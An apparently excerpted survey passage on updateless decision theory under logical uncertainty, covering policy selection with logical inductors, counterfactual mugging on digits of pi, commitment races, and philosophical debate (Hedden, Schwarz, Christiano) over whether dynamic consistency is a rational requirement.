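1. Run the inductor to day m = f(n).
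2. Consider a set of policies, each of which is a program that takes the inductor's prices on day n and returns an action.
3. Choose the policy p with the highest value of Eₘ(U(x) given that f(x) = m and the policy for x is p), where U(x) is the payoff of decision problem x.
4. Run the inductor to day n, give its prices to the chosen policy, and take the action that the policy returns.

The formula refers to an uncertain x because the market on day m may not yet trade in sentences about a number as large as n. If f(n) is the logarithm of n to base 2, rounded down, then on day 20 the inductor chooses the policy for every n from 1,048,576 to 2,097,151, and it only has to estimate which policy is best for problems in that range.

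The agent also tries a random policy now and then, so that it learns what untested policies lead to. The set of policies grows over time, but it has to grow slowly, because with too many candidates, the one with the highest estimate will usually be one the inductor has overrated. Traders can correct this by betting that all the top policies will do worse than expected, if they have time to identify them.

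Suppose an agent acts on day 1,048,576, after calculating that the 87,653rd digit of pi is even. Omega asks it for $100. Its response depends on whether the inductor had worked out the digit by day 20. If not, the inductor's credence in each value of the digit was about 0.1, as Garrabrant and colleagues would want, so its credence in "even" was about 0.5.

| On day 20 | Credence in "even" | Value of a policy of paying | When Omega asks |
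|---|---|---|---|
| The digit was unknown | about 0.5 | about $4,950 | the agent pays |
| The digit was known | about 1 | about −$100 | the agent refuses |

Like UDT1.5, the agent can still use the digit in an ordinary bet on its parity, since the best policy on day 20 is to look up the later price of "even" and bet accordingly. Armstrong asked whether an agent could look for muggings at the beginning and decide immediately what to do about them. abramdemski replied that the inductor's first credences would be too poor for the agent to recognize a mugging. He also thought that an agent needs a policy for how to respond to information, because information does not divide neatly into what the agent should use and what it should ignore.

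Policy selection also helps with the question of what would follow if an even digit were odd. On day 20 the inductor still has a credence of 0.5 in "odd", so its conditional credences about what Omega would do in that case may be reasonable. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* admits that the inductor's view of the decision problem differs from day to day, and that none of these views can be singled out as correct.

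The benefit of choosing early is easier to see when the agent actually receives the money, as in this example with invented amounts. A weak predictor puts $100 in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box. An open box beside it always holds $10. The agent can calculate what the predictor did, so by the time it chooses, taking both boxes is always worth $10 more. But if the predictor foresees this, the agent gets only $10. If the agent chooses its policy early enough, the predictor has time to work out that choice, and the best policy at that point is to take only the closed box, for $100.

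Policy selection treats anthropic facts, such as the agent's own existence, like mathematical ones. In both cases, the agent's behavior can depend on whether it chose its policy before or after learning the fact. Suppose someone creates an agent only after checking that it will plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting them to never existing. It will plant them if it chose its policy before it knew that it existed. If it began with axioms about itself or with sense data, it already knew that it existed when it chose, so it will not plant them.

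Choosing an earlier day does not help with every problem. In one case, a troll guards a bridge and blows it up whenever the agent crosses as an experiment. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying put is worth 5, and the explosion is worth 0. If the agent could prove that crossing was worth 0, it would cross only as an experiment, and crossing would then be worth 0. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this claim is provable, it is true" can also prove the claim itself. So the agent concludes that crossing is worth 0 and stays put. This proof would not be available at a sufficiently early stage, but f(n) keeps growing, so it eventually becomes available at the early stage too. Christiano doubted the argument, and abramdemski agreed that it needed a more careful check.

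### Too early or too late

abramdemski calls policy selection "a dirty trick" because nothing in it says how to choose f. A slowly growing f lets the agent pay for easier digits, but it leaves the choice of policy to an inductor with worse credences. A fast-growing f gives that inductor more sense, but also more chance to learn the very facts that the agent needed to be ignorant of. The results concern only what the agent does in the long run, and say little about whether day 20 is a good day to choose.

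A false conjecture shows the cost of choosing too early. Suppose that on day 20 the inductor has a credence of 0.9 in a conjecture, perhaps because it has held for every small number so far. Someone who can predict the agent will give it $200 if the conjecture is true, provided that it would have paid $1,000 if the conjecture were false. A policy of paying is worth

0.9 × $200 − 0.1 × $1,000 = $80,

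so the early stage chooses it. The agent later finds a counterexample. It is now certain that the conjecture is false, and it pays $1,000. At a credence of 0.8, the deal would have been worth −$40, and the agent would have refused. So a small difference in a hurried estimate costs it $1,000, and no amount of later mathematics can change the result.

A single loss doesn't show that the policy was bad, any more than losing $100 to Omega does. If nine in ten of the conjectures to which the agent gave a credence of 0.9 on day 20 are true, it makes an average of $80 per deal. But if only six in ten are true, it loses an average of $280 per deal (0.4 × $1,000 − 0.6 × $200). We have little reason to expect bias in the credence of 0.5 for a digit of pi, but early confidence in a conjecture may be badly biased. An agent that updated would correct its mistake in the next deal, while an agent that follows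 a policy fixed on day 20 would keep paying even after correcting its beliefs.

Richard Ngo suggested letting an even earlier stage decide how to use the early one. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* and in a reply to Ngo, describes the timing problem as a trade-off that no such device can remove. Extra stages better protect the agent from facts it should not act on, but they also give more power to a very early and very ignorant stage. A rule for deciding which facts to use either takes those facts into account, so that the agent has already updated on them, or ignores them and may choose badly. Soto concludes that only someone who already knew which facts to update on could solve the problem in general. Particular choices of f might still work well in the actual world.

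abramdemski's own answer to Ngo was that it would be better to respect human intuitions about which facts to treat this way. An AI that errs on the side of not updating could hand control to beings that people do not think exist, as the paperclip agent would if it gave the universe to the staple agent. An AI that errs in the other direction could miss valuable opportunities to cooperate.

### Bargaining on early beliefs

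Soto worries more broadly that updateless agents with different priors will make commitments that clash. For example, suppose two agents must divide $100 and get nothing if their demands add up to more. Each starts with a credence of 0.9 that the other will accept whatever is left. Demanding $70 then seems to be worth 0.9 × $70 = $63, which is more than the $50 from an even split, so both commit to it and both get nothing. If one of them had first worked out that the other was committed to $70, it would have done best to accept $30. Each therefore has a reason to commit before thinking about the other, which is known as a commitment race.

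Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents never need to avoid information, because they can respond to it however their earlier selves would have wanted. Soto agrees, since the agents in the example could learn anything about each other without changing their demands. His concern is that they decided in advance, from an unreliable prior, that their demands should not depend on what they learned. Yudkowsky also expects very intelligent agents to find a way to coordinate. Soto doubts that this follows from intelligence alone, since agents that are better at reaching agreements may also be better at exploiting each other.

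One commenter proposed that an agent should follow its earlier policy whatever it observes, but update fully on whatever it calculates. Such an agent would have no reason to avoid thinking, and it could still cooperate in the more common prediction problems, which do not depend on uncertainty about mathematics. It would refuse to pay in a mugging that depends on a digit of pi. The commenter was willing to accept that loss because such muggings seem rare, and an agent that saw one coming could build another agent that would pay.

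Soto replied that there is no sharp distinction between the two kinds of information, as the philosopher W. V. Quine argued. The commenter saw no difficulty, since one can count what the agent calculates internally. But this makes the source of a fact matter more than its content. An agent that read the digit from a calculator would pay Omega, while one that calculated it internally would refuse. The design in *Naturalistic Logical Updates* avoids this by treating internal and external proofs alike. Soto also replied that muggings resemble situations that arise in bargaining, that rivals may not give up the advantages of committing early, and that an agent that builds another agent to pay still has to decide to do so before it knows much. The last reply seems the strongest, because it brings back the question of timing.

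### Wyeth's objection

Wyeth, in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025), objects to the value placed on consistency itself. A prior that captures nothing about reality is a set of mistaken beliefs. Bayesians can usually tolerate this because reasonable priors tend to agree after enough evidence. An updateless agent can't rely on that convergence, because it keeps acting on its original prior after the evidence arrives.

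The problem gets worse the further back the agent goes. It could honor the commitments it would have made before it existed, in case someone was deciding whether to create it, but it would then be choosing in almost total ignorance. It could instead start from a time when it already knew the basic facts about the universe. Wyeth argues that it could not think of all its commitments at that time, because its computing power is limited, so it would need to make some of them retroactively. Defenders of updateless choice therefore want it to return to its earlier beliefs about mathematics as well, and Wyeth fears that an agent "may follow a stupid strategy forever" because of one early mathematical mistake. He would not build a robot that way, or act that way himself.

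The agent with the false conjecture is a small example, and an agent that chose all its behavior by the same procedure could do far worse. But the objection is weaker against policy selection than against a permanent prior, because f(n) grows and later decisions therefore use policies from better-informed stages. A mistake made on day 20 affects only the decisions governed by that day's policy.

### Ways to limit the damage

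In 2024, Demski defended a version of "open-minded" updatelessness, which lets an agent revise the prior it uses to judge policies. When the agent becomes aware of possibilities it had not considered, it asks which policy would have looked best if its prior had included them. In the conjecture case, it might learn that patterns of this kind often fail for large numbers, and conclude that its early credence should have been 0.6. The deal is then worth −$280, so it refuses to pay. Learning that a digit of pi is even does not suggest that 0.5 was a bad credence, so it still pays Omega.

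The distinction is attractive, but it requires the agent to separate evidence that its early credence was unreasonable from evidence that the claim is false, and a counterexample can be both. The agent must also decide what credence it should have had before it knew the answer, and the case of 2^65,536 showed how much that depends on what one imagines forgetting. A defender of the approach argues that an agent can take into account any specific danger it knows of in keeping to its policy, and that if it knows of none, it has no good reason to abandon the policy. Soto regards open-minded updatelessness as a way of looking for commitments that seem safe given present knowledge, but he does not think it removes the trade-off.

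The algorithm UDT1.01, also from 2024, is meant to make the influence of early plans measurable. Planning for everything is impossible in practice. For example, five yes-or-no observations can lead to 32 situations, and with two actions available in each, there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, policies, each with a possibly different payoff. UDT1.01 assumes that the effects of small changes in a policy roughly add up, so the agent needs to know only how a change in one situation affects what happens in the others. Its author estimates that this takes about 4,000 numbers in the example.

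The agent values an action by adding up four things:

- its effects on the future;
- its effects on the past, as when someone predicted the action;
- its effects on other branches, such as the case in which a coin landed the other way;
- a correction for the special power of early commitments, which an earlier self expects its later self to overlook.

The last three depend on an "influence measure" of how much a choice in one situation affects the others. If the total influence is limited and such cases are rare, an early self can demand only a limited number of strange sacrifices, and the agent usually acts as an ordinary one would. The agent will observe some things it never planned for, including facts about its own estimates of influence, and it has to judge these when they arise. The limit therefore protects the agent from large early mistakes only if it estimates influence well. In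 the conjecture case, it would still lose the $1,000 if the influence seemed large enough.

Wyeth's alternative is an agent that makes commitments using everything it currently knows. He calls this "Son of EDT", because it is the policy an evidential decision theorist would choose for its future self. If such an agent expected to meet Omega, it would commit to paying Omega for digits it had not yet calculated. It would refuse to pay if it first heard of the game after calculating the digit. It would reject the deal on the conjecture if it had already found the counterexample, but would accept if it had committed while its credence was still 0.9.

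Wyeth admits that this proposal has problems. A new agent that can modify itself freely might do so immediately, when it knows almost nothing. It might also make a series of increasingly obscure modifications that leave it with a policy nobody can understand. He hopes that the agent would need to do a lot of mathematics before it saw any reason to modify itself, and would know more by then. One could also prevent a new agent from modifying itself. These precautions are sensible, but they work by choosing a good time to commit, which policy selection also requires.

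Other researchers have looked for conditions under which an agent would not want to modify itself. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch results of this kind for several versions of updateless decision theory. According to *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, their theorem assumes a coherent prior and logical omniscience, so it does not cover an agent that is still learning mathematics. *Tiling Without Omniscience* tries to replace omniscience with a condition on a logical inductor, leaving an error that shrinks to zero on average as the agent learns. Even a complete success would not answer Wyeth. An agent with no wish to modify itself can still pay $1,000 for the false conjecture, because paying was a good policy according to its prior.

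*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, by Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), does not use an early prior. Its agent faces a long series of decisions, which may include bets on distant digits of pi. Hypotheses recommend options and promise rewards. The agent must keep testing every hypothesis that an efficient program can compute, and follow those whose recommendations deliver the promised rewards. The agent learns to value a bet on an unpredictable digit at its average reward, without needing a credence for every mathematical statement. But it judges hypotheses by the rewards from decisions it actually makes. When Omega asks for $100, a hypothesis that recommends refusing and promises $0 delivers the promised reward, and the agent never counts the $10,000 it might have received if the digit had been different.

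## Whether dynamic consistency is a requirement on belief (2015 to 2026)

The designs for choosing a policy early all aim to stop an agent from abandoning a plan once it has learned something. Some philosophers deny that abandoning the plan is a fault. They think a person who would have planned to pay Omega, but who refuses after calculating the digit, has made no mistake in updating or in acting on the result. Others hold that rationality links a person's beliefs at different times but does not link their choices in the same way.

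### Separate deciders

In *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015), Hedden compares a physicist who holds four different views of quantum mechanics in one day, without getting any new evidence, with a conference where a dozen physicists hold different views. Only the fickle physicist seems irrational. Hedden's explanation is that the physicists at the conference have different evidence, whereas the fickle physicist has the same evidence all day. On his account, the comparison therefore does not show that people must keep their own beliefs steady but need not agree with anyone else. He argues that what people ought to believe now does not depend directly on what they believed before, and that they should treat their own past and future opinions just as they treat other people's.

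One of his arguments concerns personal identity. A machine scans a woman in New York, destroys her body, and builds exact duplicates in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the same person as the original. But if the duplicate in Los Angeles gets new evidence, we can say what she should believe without settling that question. Conditionalization makes what she should believe depend on the answer, because it requires people to start from their own earlier credences.

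Another argument concerns memory. A coin toss sends a traveler to Shangri-La either through the mountains or by sea. If she goes by sea, her hosts will replace her memory of the voyage with a false memory of the mountains when she arrives. Suppose she goes through the mountains and is certain of this on the way. Once she arrives, her credence that she came through the mountains should fall to 0.5, since she would have the same memory whichever way she came. But she has learned nothing new about her route, so conditionalization leaves her certain.

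Hedden replaces conditionalization with a rule that concerns only a single time. Under this rule, a person's credence in H should be P(H given E), where E is all of their present evidence and P is the one rational prior. The two rules give the same results if evidence only accumulates. If a person forgets something, Hedden's rule allows them to become less confident.

Hedden's rule does not yet cover uncertainty about a digit of pi, because P is an ordinary probability function and so gives the claim that the digit is even a credence of 0 or 1 before anyone has done the calculation. One could let P cover every world that the reasoner has not ruled out, as Pettigrew's norm does, but then there would have to be a uniquely rational logical prior. Hedden does not think that anyone must be able to write this prior down, but researchers have had trouble constructing even one good logical prior,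 which makes it hard to believe that a uniquely rational one exists.

Hedden has to answer the Lewis-Teller argument to defend his view. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 in E and 0.75 in H given E, but will have a credence of only 0.65 in H after learning E. A bookmaker offers two deals and adds a cent for each one the agent accepts. The bookmaker offers the first deal before the agent learns whether E is true. The agent wins $30 if H and E are both true, loses $70 if only E is true, and loses $5 if E is false. The bookmaker offers the second deal only if the agent learns that E is true. The agent then loses $35 if H is true and wins $65 if H is false. An agent who accepts every deal offered loses about $5 whatever happens. The table shows what the deals are worth to each self when E is true.

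| Deals accepted | Earlier self's estimate, given E | Later self's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $0 |
| First only | +$5.01 | −$4.99 |
| Second only | −$9.99 | +$0.01 |
| Both | −$4.98 | −$4.98 |

Each self does better by accepting its own deal, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither accept. Hedden points out that this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners who betray each other end up worse off without either being irrational. He thinks the same is true of the two selves. Unlike the prisoners, the selves care about the same person, but they disagree about H and therefore about how to help that person.

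If Hedden is right, a loss across time does not show that updating is irrational, and a successor that refuses to pay Omega does nothing irrational. But his reply also undermines the Lewis-Teller argument for conditionalization. A defender of updating who accepts his reply needs another argument, such as that conditionalizing gives the most accurate credences on average.

### Intending and binding

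DiGiovanni applies Hedden's view to the transparent Newcomb problem. In one version, a small box contains $1,000 and a large box contains either $10,000 or nothing. A very accurate predictor has filled the large box only if it expects the agent to leave the small box regardless of what the agent sees in the large one. Before looking, an agent wants to be someone who always leaves the small box. Once the agent can see what both boxes contain, taking the small box is worth another $1,000.

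One objection is that the later self should choose a policy rather than an action, and that always leaving the small box is the most profitable policy. DiGiovanni replies that this policy is most profitable only according to the credences of someone who has not yet seen the boxes, so the objection assumes that those credences are the right standard.

Another objection is that people often get their later selves to do things those selves do not want to do. DiGiovanni thinks the intention usually changes the later self's incentives. Someone who has worked up the willpower to go to the gym may find it easier to exercise than to go home, and someone who has promised to keep a secret will feel guilty about telling it. But he finds it hard to imagine feeling bad about taking both boxes. This may not hold for everyone, since some people do feel that they should keep their side of such a bargain.

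Adam Elga argued in 2010 that a plan by itself gives no reason to act. Someone who cares only about money might face the same bet in two situations, with the same beliefs and possible winnings, except that in one of them declining the bet would break a plan. If breaking plans loses her no money, a rule against it is as arbitrary as a rule against breaking mirrors.

DiGiovanni accepts that it may be useful to convince oneself beforehand that updateless choice is rational. He worries that people will then apply it where this reason is absent, such as when no earlier self was ignorant of the logical fact in question. With a distant digit of pi, an earlier self did not know the digit, but he holds that the later self may still refuse to pay if the earlier one did not bind it to do so.

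Demski's reply in *Coherent Care* does not rely on an earlier self. He regards an agent as a collection of parts and decisions with related purposes, like the parts of an animal's body. Good advice to such an agent should not make its decisions work against one another. He also proposes judging a decision procedure as a designer would. The designer places the procedure in a problem that may use its outputs for several situations, including some that never arise, and measures the average payoff. By this test, a procedure that pays in counterfactual mugging does better than one that refuses.

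This reply is strong for a coin, but the test is less clear for a digit of pi. If the digit is even, a procedure that pays loses $100 every time the designer runs the problem. The average is $4,950 only if the designer treats the digit as random or picks its position at random. Demski acknowledges that an updateless agent needs a prior, and that it is unclear which mathematical truths this prior should include. His argument gives a reason to want one's decisions to be consistent, but it does not show that they must be consistent across cases when one of those cases is impossible.

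### A change in what one cares about

DiGiovanni says that the earlier and later selves have the same values. In 2022, Christiano argued that their values differ and that this difference causes the inconsistency.

Christiano imagines that at 7 a.m. he thinks there is a 50% chance that a bell will ring at 8. If he had to stub his toe in one of the two cases, he would not mind which. But after hearing the bell, he would much prefer to have stubbed it in the case where the bell was silent. One could say that his preferences have not changed, because he always cared about what would really happen to him and has now learned what that is. Christiano therefore considers a second example, in which someone copies him at 7 and sends the copies to two cities, and the bell rings in only one of them. Before the copying, he cares about both copies. The copy that hears the bell comes to care mostly about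 itself, although the other copy is just as real. Christiano concludes that his preferences have changed.

He compares himself to a creature whose goals change every midnight. If it wants to create beauty on Monday and happiness on Tuesday, it has a reason on Monday to prevent the change, but pursuing happiness on Tuesday is not irrational. Similarly, a person who sees that the large box is empty stops caring about the versions of themselves who might have seen it full.

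Christiano reasons differently about money for a good cause. He would give up $1 so that his copy in the other city could have $2, because the copy would spend it equally well, and hearing the bell would not change this. If there is only one city, he thinks it would not be irrational for a mind either to keep caring about the people who would have existed if the bell had done otherwise, or to stop. His own altruism mostly persists, partly because he is unsure whether his world is real or exists only in someone else's reasoning. He is therefore tentatively comfortable with updateless choice, but he does not think the wish to avoid inconsistency is much of an argument for it.

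If Christiano is right, updating one's credence is not the mistake, since a person can be certain that the bell rang and still care about the case in which it stayed silent. But his best argument does not carry over to a digit of pi. It uses two cities to show that both copies are real, and an even digit of pi is even in both. It is more natural to say that the reasoner always cared about the cases that were really possible and has discovered that one case was impossible. Christiano notes that people's intuitions may depend on whether chance or logical necessity determined if the bell rang, but he does not settle the question.

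Dai asked whether Christiano would, and should, alter his own brain if he could, so that his future selves kept caring about both copies. He also questioned the idea that an agent should arrange a compromise among its future copies. If the alteration works, all the copies will want the same thing and have nothing to compromise about. If the compromise is among the copies that would have existed without the alteration, it is unclear why their preferences should count.

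Christiano answered that one should resolve to keep caring about the copies if possible, but he did not particularly want to restore values that had already changed. He was unsure whether to prevent changes of preference in general, unless doing so required very little sacrifice. But if one's preferences would change at random to either A or B, he thought it worth a sacrifice to have a suitable mixture of the two instead. In this case, the agent already cares about the mixture.

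This argument supports the program that writes a successor. Unless the program intervenes, its successor will care only about the even case or only about the odd one. Giving the two cases equal weight favors paying, so the program should build a successor that keeps weighting them equally. But the argument doesn't give a reason to pay if you already know the digit and no longer care about the odd case.

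A commenter objected that future selves who stand to gain from each other can often cooperate anyway, if they see their choices as linked. Fixing their values in advance mainly adds one-way transfers, from selves who can help to selves who would benefit, at a rate the present self thinks fair. Counterfactual mugging is one such transfer, since the successor that pays gets nothing back. Another commenter compared fixing a later self's values to brainwashing. Christiano agreed that an agent should respect its future selves' values much as it respects other people's, but he thought the case for preventing a change was unusually clear here.

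### Schwarz's case for norms over time

The dispute so far is about action. In epistemology, *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* (Schwarz 2025) defends a direct link between past and present beliefs, which Hedden rejects. Schwarz imagines someone who spends a week building an exact duplicate of their own brain in a vat and then switches it on. The builder and the duplicate now have the same experiences and apparent memories. If a person's evidence consists only of these, the builder's evidence no longer indicates which of the two they are. A rule that ties belief to present evidence would lower the builder's confidence that they are an ordinary person to about 1/2. Schwarz thinks the builder should stay confident, because they have learned nothing unexpected.

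He gives several reasons. The builder would predictably lose true beliefs, such as where they went to school, and could also lose money. For example, if they copied their whole body, they might pay $0.90 on Monday for a bet that pays $1 if they once went to school, and sell it back on Saturday for $0.60. They could also manipulate their own beliefs. Someone afraid that a lump in their neck is cancer could arrange for 100 duplicates with harmless lumps, and would then be about 99% confident that their own was harmless.

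One could blame these results on loss of evidence, so Schwarz adds a case in which nobody forgets anything. A coin has a 99% chance of landing heads. On heads, you wake in one of 100 similar rooms, and 99 copies of your friend Pedro wake in the others. On tails, Pedro wakes in one room and 99 copies of you wake in the rest. You wake and notice that you are not Pedro. If you treat every room as equally likely to be yours, then

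P(heads given not Pedro) = (0.99 × 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99) = 0.5.

But you were 99% confident of heads before you went to sleep, and you knew then that you would not wake up as Pedro. Schwarz says you should still be 99% confident. His principle allows the decider in the charity problem to update, because she could not have known beforehand that she would become a decider.

Critics of such norms ask why people should adopt a revised version of their own old credences when someone else's may be just as good. Schwarz answers that conditionalization governs how one state of mind should develop into the next, and does not require anyone to look up an old credence and adopt it. Abelard Podgorski had defended a similar view in *A Reply to the Synchronist* (2016). Hedden replied that there might be requirements on reasoning, provided they derive from more basic requirements on what to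 believe at a single time.

Schwarz gives the example of a person who watches someone put two apples into an empty box and take one out. The person should believe that one apple is left, and to do so they must retain the earlier information. Schwarz adds in *Dynamic rationality* that if only present sensory input counted as evidence, people would have to give up most of their beliefs about their surroundings whenever they closed their eyes. Hedden can reply that a present memory is also evidence, so they disagree mainly about cases where memory fails. Schwarz counts forgetting as a departure from ideal rationality, although it may be sensible for creatures with limited minds.

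He says the same about working on a mathematical problem, since an ideal reasoner would already know the answer. His arguments for ideal agents therefore do not directly cover learning a digit of pi. But he also notes that we should not be certain whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, even though our evidence probably settles it. A norm on processes has an advantage here. Calculating the digit does not change what a reasoner's evidence entails about it, but it does change the reasoner's state of mind, and we can ask how that state should change.

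Schwarz holds that a person's beliefs must fit together over time, but he does not require their actions to add up to the best plan. He calls a plan "rationally choosable" if it would be rational to pick from a list of plans, and "rationally implementable" if following it is rational at every step. He finds that an attractive form of causal decision theory makes some plans choosable but not implementable. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, he explains that a person controls only the present choice, so what would happen if they chose differently at other times is irrelevant.

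### Bets on the truth and bets on what one would do

A Dutch strategy exploits a reasoner who calculates the digit without becoming certain of it, and counterfactual mugging penalizes one who becomes certain and acts on that certainty. These results from earlier sections are compatible, though they seem to conflict, because the payoffs in the two cases depend on different things.

Suppose a reasoner plans to keep a credence of 0.5 that the digit is even, whatever the calculation shows. Before the calculation, a bookmaker sells it a bet for $0.25 that pays $0.50 if the digit is even. If the calculation shows that the digit is even, the bookmaker then gives the reasoner $0.50 in return for a promise to pay $1 if the digit is even. The reasoner gains $0.25 on the first bet and loses $0.50 on the second, for a net loss of $0.25. If the digit is odd, the bookmaker offers no second bet, and the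 reasoner still loses the $0.25 it paid for the first. The payoff of each bet depends only on the digit, not on what the reasoner would have done after a different result.

Omega pays the $10,000 only if the digit is odd, but the payment also depends on what the reasoner would do on finding it even. The response to "even" therefore affects the payoff in both cases, and a reasoner who acts on its new certainty considers only the even case. In an ordinary bet, the response to "even" affects the payoff only in the even case. Suppose a reasoner is choosing a policy for whether to buy a $1 bet on "even" at price p once it has found that the digit is even. Buying adds 0.5 × (1 − p) to the policy's expected value, so it is a good policy at any price below $1. A reasoner who gives the two cases equal weight will therefore bet just like someone who is certain that the digit is even.

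The table compares four reasoners who have all found that the digit is even.

| Credence in "even" | How the reasoner chooses | Highest price for a $1 bet on "even" | When Omega asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | best action by its new credence | $1 | refuses |
| 1 | best policy, with equal weight on both cases | $1 | pays |
| 0.5 (never updates) | best policy by its old credence | $1 | pays |
| 0.5 (never updates) | best action by its old credence | $0.50 | pays, if it expects Omega to have predicted its choice |

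Of the four reasoners, only the one that chooses actions by an outdated credence is vulnerable to the Dutch strategy, and only the one that chooses actions by its new credence gives up the chance of $10,000. The other two avoid both problems, and one of them has updated fully, so neither result counts against becoming certain of the digit.

This does not settle whether one ought to pay. Someone who thinks the earlier ranking of policies is still the right standard will choose a policy and pay. Schwarz's Dutch book argument uses a weaker premise, that an ideally rational person who cares only about money does not knowingly accept an avoidable sure loss. Refusing Omega satisfies that premise because it never leads to a sure loss.

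### Credence and decision weight

The two reasoners who choose policies accept the same bets and both pay Omega. One is certain that the digit is even but gives both cases equal weight when choosing, and the other supposedly never updated. If they behave alike, it is unclear how a credence differs from a decision weight.

Frank Ramsey described a degree of belief as, roughly, how far we are prepared to act on it, an approach that Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, notes has become less popular. For these reasoners, it gives two answers: their bets on the digit suggest a credence of 1, while their willingness to give up $100 in one case for $10,000 in the other suggests 0.5. The bets are the better guide to belief, because they depend only on whether the digit is even. The reasoner who "never updates" might also tell people that the digit is even and use that in further calculations.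 It would then be odd to say that this reasoner had no opinion about the digit merely because its formula still contained 0.5.

Some philosophers define credence without referring to action. Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024), in *Belief about Probability*, hold that credences are beliefs about evidential probabilities, and Lennertz (2025) defends the related view that every credence is a thought about how probable something is. On either view, a reasoner can think that "even" is certain and still give the odd case half the weight in choosing, because that weight is not a thought about how probable "odd" is. We therefore cannot tell from the other reasoner's choices alone whether it has failed to update, since that depends on what it thinks about the evidence.

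A decision weight might instead measure how much the agent cares about a case. Dai has suggested that all probabilities could be understood as degrees of caring. A commenter on *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs* replied that people who confuse probability with what they want will lose a lot of poker games. That is true of a player who ignores what each card shows when betting. But a player who cares equally about every possible deal, and chooses the best policy for responding to each hand, will play ordinary poker.

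A more serious problem is that caring does not explain why the weights should be equal. If an agent gave the odd case a weight of only 0.005, a policy of paying would be worth 0.005 × $10,000 − 0.995 × $100 = −$49.50, so the agent would refuse. We can criticize that weight if it is the agent's earlier credence, because about half the known digits of pi are even and the agent had no reason to think this one was different, but if it only expresses concern, the agent has not misjudged anything. Similarly, evidence that such patterns often fail shows that a credence of 0.9 in the false conjecture was too high, but not that anyone cared about the wrong thing.

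One supporter of the view that probabilities are degrees of caring applied it to the question of which possible universe one is in, but kept ordinary probabilities for logical uncertainty. He said he might change his mind if he came to believe that logically inconsistent universes exist. Without that belief, the equal weights in the mugging are best understood as a credence that the reasoner held before the calculation and has since given up.
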